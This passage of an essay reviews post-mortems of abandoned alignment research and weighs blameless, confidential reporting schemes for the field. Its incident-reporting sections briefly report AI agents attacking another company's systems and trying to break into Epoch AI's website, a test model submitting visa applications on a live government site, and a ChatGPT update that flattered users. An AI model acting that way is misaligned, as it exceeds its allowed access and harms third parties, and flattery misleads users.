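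*Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes an earlier company, AISafety.com. It planned to use the language model GPT-3 to automate office work for businesses, which would provide data for alignment research in exchange. Elverlin invested about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, contributed another $50,000.

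Elverlin had also recorded his odds of success. In November 2021, he gave the company a 20% chance, and his colleagues agreed. In his grant application, he put the chance of failure at 60%, which doesn't match, but he may have made the estimates at different times. He became more confident in spring 2022, when a large company paid for a preliminary project. These estimates make it much easier to judge the decision to start, because they show that he thought failure was more likely than success.

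After 18 months, the customer had begun its own competing project, and Microsoft was preparing to add language models to its office software. The research idea had also weakened. Elverlin had hoped that GPT-3's mistakes in business tasks revealed a general inability to reason strategically, but experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 was simply less capable. He stopped in mid-April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

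Elverlin may have lost more time earlier. A reader commented that the team could have tested demand by doing the customer's work by hand before building any software, and Elverlin agreed that they "plausibly could have failed faster". His original post doesn't include that lesson, and he might never have recorded it if he had kept the account private.

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* pairs mistakes with changes, so Google's engineers would probably find its format the most familiar. The organizer invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment. Of 298 applicants, only about 15 took part, which the organizer attributes mainly to starting two weeks late. One reason for the delay was a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which only the organizer turned out to be able to write. Another was a colleague's custom software for ranking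 applicants, which took several days to fix. Next time, the organizer will promise feedback to only 50 people, review applications by hand, and allow at least three months to prepare.

Anyone can check whether the organizer makes these changes. The changes may not have been enough to fill the programme, though, because some of the 298 might have dropped out anyway. Late starts and outages are also much easier to diagnose than bad ideas.

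### Research that a continuing group gave up

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain that they and much of the field had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders without any way to check whether the features the method found were the true ones. They therefore tested it on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. The test included requests disguised with tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training.

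They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features handled familiar requests but did clearly worse on the new ones, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

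Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. They had used autoencoders to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to rely on the brackets.

The team didn't think this result alone justified changing direction, but other researchers were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did about as well even at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the paper's five authors, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

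Smith and colleagues suggest that other researchers spend less time improving the usual technical scores and more time learning why autoencoders fail at useful tasks. They would return to autoencoder research for a particularly important and tractable idea, or if there were real progress on the method's main flaws. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post on the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, also accepts that ambitious work on autoencoders may be worthwhile, but distinguishes this from believing that the current ones are good.

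Google DeepMind's team explained the decision without saying how much staff time or computing it had spent. In an earlier update, the team had named scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, so readers can see that its priorities changed, but not when the team first had doubts or who had them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues cited a growing number of such negative results as their reason for running a more direct test. They tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This shows that negative results can shape what people study next, but it doesn't show how many researchers avoided a dead end because of them.

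In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment non-profits, began looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine-learning methods. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left in the project to keep it as their main effort.

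Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Leaving the question open was honest, but each answer has different implications for another group considering the same approach. Outsiders can't settle the question because MIRI kept the research private.

The statement does give a rough timeline. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at the concrete results, and a year later it gave up on the programme. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but this covers the whole institute, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Some staff on the failed programme left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new work. Nine days after the statement, MIRI told subscribers in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) only that there had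 been "less concrete progress than we expected" and that it was scaling the research back.

Redwood Research's account of its adversarial training project is harder to follow because several people supplied the details. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood wanted a text generator that never wrote a passage in which somebody got hurt. Its staff admitted in September 2022 that they "fell well short of that target", because failures still appeared in random samples of the model's output. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still accepted their paper, so a publication list can look successful even when the project behind it missed its goal.

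Much of the rest comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, in comments he posted in 2023. He wrote that the team had pursued two ambitious goals at once and should have begun with the simplest case. After the paper, the team tried simpler versions for several months before deciding to stop, which Steinhardt thought it should have done after one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing earlier research, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on an essentially standard problem. He believed Redwood had since learned to pay more attention to other people's work.

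### The six items compared

| Account | Aim | Timeline | Cost | Contributing factors | What others should avoid | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinal Research | Yes | Detailed | Investment, savings and computing | Many, often put as personal failings | Yes | Wound down the company |
| AISafety.com (Elverlin) | Yes | Detailed | Own money and a grant | Yes | Some, partly from a reader | Ended the business |
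| Five-week programme (*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*) | Yes | Length of the delay | No | Yes | Yes | Specific changes for next time |
| Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues) | Yes | No dates for its doubts | No | Technical ones | Yes | New research priorities |
| MIRI | In general terms | By year | Whole institute only | Three possibilities, unresolved | Very little | Staff changes and a search for new plans |
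| Redwood Research, with Steinhardt's comments | Yes | Approximate, from Steinhardt | Whole organization only, from outside critics | Mostly from Steinhardt | Mostly from Steinhardt | More attention to earlier research; new projects |

None of the three continuing groups reported how much effort went into the work it gave up, and only Steinhardt comes close to saying when a group should have stopped. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much effort any of them could have avoided.

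The founders disclosed more about money and timing, perhaps because, like Makani's engineers, they no longer had a business to protect. They also had an easier task, because one person can describe a small company from memory, while a research team has to agree on what happened and may need its employer's permission to publish. Six accounts are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Published accounts cover only the failures that somebody chose to write up. Redwood's critics believed that it had never published a significant part of its research. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization close to MIRI, held a post-mortem weekend, but one person who discussed the center's failures there couldn't recall anyone publishing the results.

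### A retrospective on the field's plan

Some failures belong to no single group. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, compares the state of AI safety with the plan its author thought the field was following in 2024. That plan was to slow dangerous development through companies' voluntary commitments, use fairly capable AI systems to do safety research, and turn the results into technical and political solutions.

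The author names several ambitious research agendas that, despite continuing work, haven't "really paid off in a massive way". They include mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, and the Alignment Research Center's attempts to make models reveal what they know. This public admission is valuable because it comes from someone who had supported parts of the plan. But a massive payoff is a high standard, and the author doesn't explain what went wrong with each agenda or what resources it used. A researcher deciding whether to join one would learn little more than that an informed colleague is disappointed.

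The discussion of voluntary commitments is closer to a post-mortem because readers can check its claims. The author had helped promote the idea that companies would stop development if tests showed dangerous capabilities, and now thinks it is unlikely to work. As evidence, the post says that most companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's and that Anthropic later loosened its own.

One reader objected that the plan had belonged to one circle of researchers in Berkeley, not to the whole field. If so, it is unclear who should carry out a full review, because no one group owned the plan. The author reports writing the series very quickly. *Have we already lost?* answers its title's question with no, and gives as one reason for hope that simple, practical safety methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. That assessment came three months before an incident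 that prompted OpenAI to publish a long report.

### Whether Redwood's failure was obvious

In 2023, outside critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They quoted its admission that the adversarial training project had missed its target and called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models resist deliberate attacks, yet on one standard image test, the best systems still got fewer than half the answers right after attackers made barely visible changes. Redwood's problem was harder because it allowed attackers to make any change. The critics thought a more thorough reading of earlier research could have saved considerable time and money.

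Steinhardt replied that judging research this way would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. After a project fails, he argued, someone can always tell a convincing story about why it was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects, and could have told the same story if those projects had failed. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but had been too slow to realize that its methods weren't working.

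Most of the evidence the critics cited about earlier attempts was available before Redwood began, so their criticism can't be dismissed entirely as hindsight. Steinhardt himself said that a randomly chosen machine-learning researcher would have called the goal infeasible. Both sides therefore agreed that the odds had looked poor, but Steinhardt thought the possible reward justified the attempt. A written estimate from the start, like Elverlin's 20%, would have shown whether Redwood knew how unlikely success was, but it wouldn't have settled whether the project was worth the money.

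The exchange changed some minds. The critics said they had not meant to condemn the choice of problem and promised to make that clearer in their post. They still thought a team entering a crowded field should bring a new idea, while Steinhardt still thought most research projects were not ambitious enough. He accepted part of their criticism when he described the delays. As Redwood's adviser, he had a reason to defend it but also knew details the critics didn't.

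Redwood's openness gave critics some of their best evidence for an assessment that also covered the group's staffing, workplace culture and more than $21 million in funding. The critics also praised Redwood for being willing to abandon approaches that weren't working. Other groups could reasonably conclude that disclosing dead ends can expose them to criticism or that it can earn them praise.

### Whether MIRI owes a post-mortem

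MIRI's admission drew praise and demands for more disclosure. When MIRI repeated Soares's verdict in a 2024 strategy update, one commenter admired the humility it must have taken to change course. But *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people hesitate to propose unusual ideas partly because they picture MIRI trying something, failing, and not writing it up. This is a guess about what other people think, unsupported by any survey.

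In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which projects had failed, which of those had been justified by what MIRI knew at the time, and how much money MIRI had spent on them. An employee, not speaking for MIRI as a whole, replied that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't fit the programme that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant another project or misremembered.

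The employee also offered some lessons: projects need an owner with a clear vision, smaller and clearer projects succeed more often, and MIRI's estimates of success seem fairly accurate. The last would be the most useful to a donor, but only if MIRI published the estimates so that others could compare them with the results. In response to the demand for more detail, the employee said that MIRI wants donors who will fund varied, speculative work without a full justification of each project, and that donors who want that justification should give MIRI less.

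On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post, presented partly as an April Fool's joke, that treated humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI as very poor. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman (2025) took this as an admission that the movement's strategy had failed, and thought such an admission called for "open-minded postmortem discussion, not just a pivot".

One respondent assumed that MIRI had examined the failure internally, and thought the important question was whether its new approach worked, not whether it had made its reasoning public. Hoffman gave no credit for discussion that hadn't led to improvements outsiders could see. Another respondent, who followed these organizations closely, couldn't tell which failures Hoffman meant. Hoffman partly meant the founding of OpenAI, which he saw as a result of the movement's efforts.

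A private review could be enough for MIRI to learn from its mistakes, but other groups would learn nothing from it. The case for a public account is stronger for the 2017 research than for the strategy as a whole, because the research had a start, an end and people in charge, and another group might still try something similar. MIRI fears that its research could speed up the development of dangerous AI, which is a reason to keep some details secret. It could still describe the general approach, the staff time it took, and when its leaders began to lose hope.

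### Incident reports from AI companies

AI companies publish much more detailed analyses when a product fails. In September 2025, Anthropic explained how three technical faults had made its Claude models give some users worse answers, and why its own tests hadn't caught the problem. Earlier that year, OpenAI published two accounts of an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the second, it disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. This is a useful second story because it explains why a warning was ignored. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

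In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published separate reports on a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems during a security test. METR's report gave readers an account from outside OpenAI, which most of the research retrospectives lack.

These reports cover products and security, so they can't show whether a company is equally open about its research. An account of why a safety test missed a fault doesn't reveal how long a team kept working on a method after it stopped showing promise. The companies also had less freedom to stay silent, because outsiders had already noticed the damage in all three cases. When a research team drops a method, usually nobody outside is waiting for an explanation, unless donors ask for one, as they did with MIRI.

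## The argument for carrying blameless norms into alignment research, premise by premise

Alignment groups usually disclose a dead end only if they choose to, and their accounts tend to leave out how much effort it took and when people began to doubt it. The case for borrowing blameless norms is that groups would fill these gaps if people had less to fear. It depends on four premises:

1. Groups withhold dead ends largely because people fear blame.
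2. Blameless rules would remove that fear.
3. Protected reports would be candid and would reach the people about to repeat the mistake.
4. The field would save more than the reports cost.

A weakness in any of these premises limits the whole argument. For instance, if fear is only a small part of why people stay silent, even a perfectly kept promise not to punish anyone will produce few extra reports.

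### Fear and the other reasons for silence

Fear would be reasonable in a field where the people who read a post-mortem may also assess its author's next grant. It could explain why the published accounts leave out when the doubts began, since a critic would especially want to know that. Another possible explanation is that nobody recorded the doubts.

The closest survey evidence comes from other sciences. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* describes a survey of researchers about null, or negative, results that the publisher Springer Nature ran at the end of 2024. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) published the findings in *The state of null results*. Its chapter *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* covers 1,489 people who had such results and thought sharing them was important but had never tried. Of these, 69% expected journals to reject the work, 52% didn't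 know which journal to try, and 32% saw no incentive. Only 21% worried about what their peers would think, 16% about embarrassment and 13% about their careers.

Alignment researchers can post on LessWrong without a journal's approval, so the two most common obstacles to publishing hardly apply to them. Fear may therefore account for more of what they still leave unpublished. A dead end is also harder to admit than a null result, because a flawless experiment can produce a null result, while a post-mortem of a dead end may show that the group ignored a null result for months.

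The same chapter suggests that the fear is somewhat exaggerated. Among 1,228 researchers who had published null results, 8% said their peers had viewed them negatively and 6% said their careers had suffered. But people who expected trouble may never have published. The chapter also reports that 20% had a bad experience and 16% didn't, without accounting for the rest. One American physicist lost a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, though that was a result of exposing somebody else's failure.

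Lack of time is an obvious rival explanation. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. None concerns blame: they say they already work with everyone they want to reach, don't know how to write such papers, and are too busy.

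But all of them apply to successes as well, and groups do find time to write about their successes. The difference is more likely because a success brings reputation and funding while a dead end usually brings neither, and a promise not to punish people doesn't change that.

Researchers at companies may not have a choice about what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a review in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. People avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication. A company also has a commercial reason to keep its dead ends private, because a rival that repeats them loses time.

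Some groups withhold work because it could be dangerous. Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) to contain information hazards, meaning findings that would speed up the development of highly capable AI. Any new technical project that could conceivably speed up that development starts as secret. Employees may not even reveal that the company is interested in a known technique for training networks faster. Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before anything private becomes public.

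A dead end can be hazardous in this sense. A training method that fails to make a model honest may still make it learn faster, and a list of methods that don't speed up training is useful to anyone looking for one that does. A group can also use the danger as an excuse to withhold a report. Conjecture's policy expressly excludes reputational hazards, but outsiders can't tell whether a group withheld a report because it was dangerous or embarrassing. Someone outside the group could read the report under a promise of secrecy and tell others which reason applied.

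| Reason for silence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Fear of blame | A credible promise not to punish |
| Lack of time | A short template and paid hours for filling it in |
| Lack of reward | Credit for good post-mortems in hiring and grants |
| Competition | A delay before release, or rivals who agree to disclose too |
| Information hazards | An outside reader and restricted circulation |

Only the first row calls for blameless rules. Fear is probably not the main reason that groups publish nothing about a dead end, so the premise is too strong as stated. Fear better explains what people leave out when they do write. In the 2007 study, for example, operators confessed readily but gave managers a version kinder to the staff. Blameless rules might therefore improve the quality of reports more than they increase their number.

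### Who can promise not to punish

The FAA could waive a pilot's penalty because the FAA imposed it. In research, no single body controls all the penalties. An employer can waive its own, but it can't bind a funder, a hiring committee at another organization, or colleagues.

A funder could make a promise of its own. This invented draft adapts the FAA's terms:

- We will not shorten, reduce or reclaim a current grant because the group reports a dead end.
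- We will not use the report, or anything we learn from it, when we assess the group's later applications.
- The group must send the report within 60 days of stopping the project.
- The waiver does not cover invented data, misuse of money or false statements in earlier reports.
- We may act on the same facts if we learn them from another source.

The promise about current grants is easy to enforce because it concerns money the funder has already awarded, and the funder can write the promise into the contract. It would also have helped the team in the checker example, who kept going partly because they assumed the funder would want unspent money back.

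The promise not to hold a reported dead end against later applications is much weaker. The FAA has to find a violation and announce a penalty, so a pilot knows if the agency has broken its promise. A funder can reject an application without giving a reason. Publishing statistics wouldn't help much. Suppose a funder accepts 40% of applications, and 20 of its 100 applicants have reported a dead end. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 24 percentage points between their success rate and that of the other 80, so a severe penalty could go unnoticed.

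A funder might do better to offer grantees something they can check. It could pay for the weeks a group spends writing its post-mortem and finding its next project. It could also give credit for the post-mortem, much as Experiments in Assessment WG's *Evaluating negative and null results* encourages funders and institutes to count such results when they assess researchers. This would address the lack of reward and some of the fear.

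A few funders supply most of the grant money in alignment, so two or three of them could protect much of the field by signing the same waiver. But a grantmaker may also hear about a dead end socially, and the draft above would leave them free to act on it. According to Transformer, almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners at the same office or at a leading AI company.

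Blameless rules can remove most of the formal penalties that an employer controls and some of those that a funder controls, but nobody can guarantee that a researcher's peers won't hold a mistake against them.

### An intermediary for alignment research

If readers can't forget what they read about a colleague, an intermediary could remove the colleague's name before they read the report. NASA does this for pilots, and others have copied it. Hooey counted 12 other countries with similar aviation systems in 2021. Connell describes how NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs agreed in 2000 to build one for the department's hospitals. That system could rely on a federal law protecting its data from legal discovery, but an alignment intermediary would probably lack that protection.

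An intermediary for alignment research could follow NASA's steps, with an analyst calling the team to ask what it had believed at each stage. But analysts would be hard to find. NASA can hire veterans of the jobs described in the reports. Alignment is too young to have many retired experts, so the analyst would often be a colleague or competitor of the person reporting.

Removing names also protects researchers much less than pilots. If three groups are working on an agenda and one reports a dead end, an outsider has a one-in-three chance of guessing which group it was. Members of the other two groups, who most need to read the report, have a one-in-two chance because they know their own group didn't write it. A funder that has seen the groups' progress reports may be able to identify the group without guessing. NASA can blur the date and omit the airline without losing the lesson, but a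 research report must include the method, model and data to be useful as a warning.

Pooling reports doesn't solve this within one agenda. Suppose two of the three groups report dead ends and the intermediary says only that two groups have failed. To an outsider, each group has a two-in-three chance of being one of them, and the third group knows exactly which two failed. Pooling works better across agendas. An annual digest based on 20 groups could explain why people kept working on an approach after the evidence went against it, without making any group easy to identify. Research managers could learn from the digest, but it wouldn't warn anyone about a particular method.

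Delaying a report offers some protection if the group has new funding by the time it appears, but fewer people get the warning in time. If ten groups would start similar work at an even rate over two years, a report released after one year is too late for five of them. The loss may be greater in a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety non-profit Apollo Research told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

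Confidentiality can also keep a report from the people who could use it. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About* reports that Todd Hauptli, who represents airport executives, told a US Senate hearing that airports weren't getting all the safety information they wanted. Many airports are subject to public-records laws, so others sometimes withhold reports from them for fear they will be published. Yet the airport is usually best placed to change a confusing sign. An intermediary at a public university might have the same difficulty getting reports.

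In alignment, post-mortems circulated privately would mostly fail to reach newcomers. Conjecture's policy has a category for information shared only with chosen groups, and gives the example of something both Conjecture and Redwood know. A university lab about to rebuild a failed lie detector probably isn't one of those groups.

One way around this is to keep the reports private and let people ask about them. A researcher planning a project would send the intermediary a one-page description. If it resembled a dead end on file, the intermediary would ask the earlier group whether it was willing to talk, and would identify the group only with its permission. The researcher would get the warning in time to use it, and only someone with a practical reason to know would learn the group's name. However, the researcher would have to trust the intermediary with an unpublished idea, and too few people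 might check unless funders asked applicants to.

Dangerous reports would need stricter handling. After the September 2001 attacks, NASA received more reports about aviation security and found them so sensitive that it proposed a separate system with extra protections. An alignment intermediary could similarly keep dangerous reports out of its general files and let only a few people read them.

It is probably best to split the document. The group would publish the technical result under its own name, since disguising it seldom works, and send the intermediary the account of who believed what and when, which can go into a pooled digest. Publishing the technical result can warn others without revealing the awkward details.

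### Recent proposals for confidential reporting in AI

Several organizations have proposed confidential reporting for AI, often citing aviation. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from a US advocacy group, recommends a voluntary national system that would let people reveal their identity only to the system's staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system in recommending that developers and users report incidents involving AI products already in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's AI rules by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

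The most developed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Nvidia, Cisco and other companies published as a draft in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a confidential report within four business days if, for example, one of their AI agents broke into somebody else's system. They would also report certain near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the plan as a way to learn rather than to assign blame or enforce rules.

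SAFE resembles NASA's system less than its backers suggest. NASA's system excludes accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as responding to them. The Safety Board reads flight recorders, although an Nvidia executive told Axios that NASA's system draws on them. SAFE copies the aviation system's confidentiality but not its waiver, and it has no formal safe harbour, meaning protection from legal consequences for those who report.

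GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying out safe harbours. Its proposal comes closest to covering research, because it would include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. But it would still cover only cases where a model does something harmful or nearly harmful, so the lie detector that never worked would not be reportable.

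The US government has since asked for disclosure more bluntly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Like the FAA's failed 1975 programme, this arrangement sends reports to the government's own officials instead of an independent intermediary.

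Two small organizations published post-mortems without any such order. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Trajectory disclosed its own lapses, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave, and it is still in business, which is encouraging. But Neely thinks that knowing the other would publish kept each organization honest. A group that abandons a research project usually has no other party that will publish an account of it.

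None of these proposals covers abandoned research, and extending them to it would be awkward. A deadline of four business days suits a break-in but not a project that has been fading for months. An alignment intermediary could still use an AI incident system's secure storage and draw on its experience in removing names.

### What a report has to save

Whether a report is worth writing depends on the hours it takes and the chance that it saves another group some work. It breaks even when:

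chance of saving another group = (hours to write + readers × reading hours each) ÷ hours that group would save

The following figures are assumptions, not measurements. Each report has 60 readers, and a researcher-month is 160 hours. The short note describes the method, data, result and limits. The full post-mortem adds interviews, a timeline and an outside reviewer, and the last column also includes a company's approval process.

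| | Short note | Full post-mortem | With company approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write and review | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| Hours for 60 people to read | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Total hours | 25 | 90 | 180 |
| Break-even chance if it would save 3 researcher-months | 5% | 19% | 38% |
| Break-even chance if it would save 12 researcher-months | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that another group would start the same work, a 40% chance that it would find the report first, and a 50% chance that the report would change its plans. The chance of saving that group time is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. At that chance, the short note just passes if it would save three researcher-months. The full post-mortem passes only if the saving is close to a year, and the version with company approval fails in both cases.

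These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In a crowded area, several groups might start the same work, which would make the chance much higher. If nobody searches the archive, the chance is close to zero. Submitting to journals could also multiply the work. A medical researcher in Denmark said in Springer Nature's survey that the team did six months of extra work for one journal, which then rejected the paper, and spent two years sending it to 11 more.

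A full post-mortem can be worth the time if the group also learns from it. If it helps four researchers stop their next failed project one week earlier, it saves 4 × 40 = 160 hours, well over the 90 it takes. The evidence on debriefs makes some benefit plausible but doesn't show how many weeks a research group would save. A group can therefore have good reason to hold a full post-mortem for its own use and publish only the short note.

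A report can also do harm by discouraging work that would have succeeded. Suppose that, given the report's findings, another attempt would still have a 5% chance of success. If success would be worth more than 20 times the cost of the attempt, a reader who gives up because of the report makes a mistake. Some alignment researchers believe that success in their work would be worth that much. The group should therefore state in the short note what it didn't test, so that readers don't conclude that a whole approach is hopeless.

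Even a report that clearly benefits the field may not get written, because one group spends the time writing it and others get most of the savings. A funder that supports both the group that failed and the group about to repeat the failure pays for the wasted work twice, and paying for ten hours of somebody's time to write a report is a cheap way to avoid that. Funders therefore have a stronger financial reason than groups to want these reports, even though grantees have reason to fear what funders will do with them.

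### What funders would lose

Some opponents of protection would accept everything above but object that funders need to know who performs badly. Alignment has limited money and, some people believe, limited time. If a group repeatedly continues for a year after its evidence has collapsed, its next grant should probably go to somebody else. The date on which it should have stopped is among the best evidence a funder could have, and a blameless system would hide it. Pilots have to pass regular tests of competence, but funders may have little except a research group's record to judge it by.

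A defender of blameless norms can reply that without protection the funder wouldn't get this information anyway, because the group wouldn't write it down. But this reply depends on fear being the main cause of silence, which the survey evidence doesn't support. A funder can also require an account of failed work as a condition of the grant, though groups forced to report to their funder are likely to give little detail.

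A better reply is to use separate channels, as English hospitals do. The grant report would carry the group's name and cover what it spent, forecast and delivered, and when the project ended. The funder could judge the group on that report, including any pattern of missed forecasts. The post-mortem would cover who had doubts, why the group continued and what it would do differently. The people deciding on grants wouldn't read it. A funder with enough staff could give the two documents to different people, and a smaller one could send the post-mortem to an intermediary.

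Keeping the post-mortem separate from the grant report would preserve much of what funders need, since a good grant report with forecasts made in advance contains more evidence of performance than most funders now receive. But the two documents overlap. Both should include the date a project ended, and anyone who knows the field can often work out the rest. Separation fails altogether if the group publishes its post-mortem.

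Protection also creates a difficulty for the intermediary. Suppose it has received three post-mortems from one group, each showing that the director overruled everyone who wanted to stop, and it learns that a funder is about to renew the group's grant. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the name attached, but wasting 18 months of research is neither a crime nor an accident. If the intermediary warns the funder, other groups will stop writing to it, but if it says nothing, the money goes to a director it has good reason to distrust. It could urge the group to tell the funder itself, but it couldn't require the group to do so.
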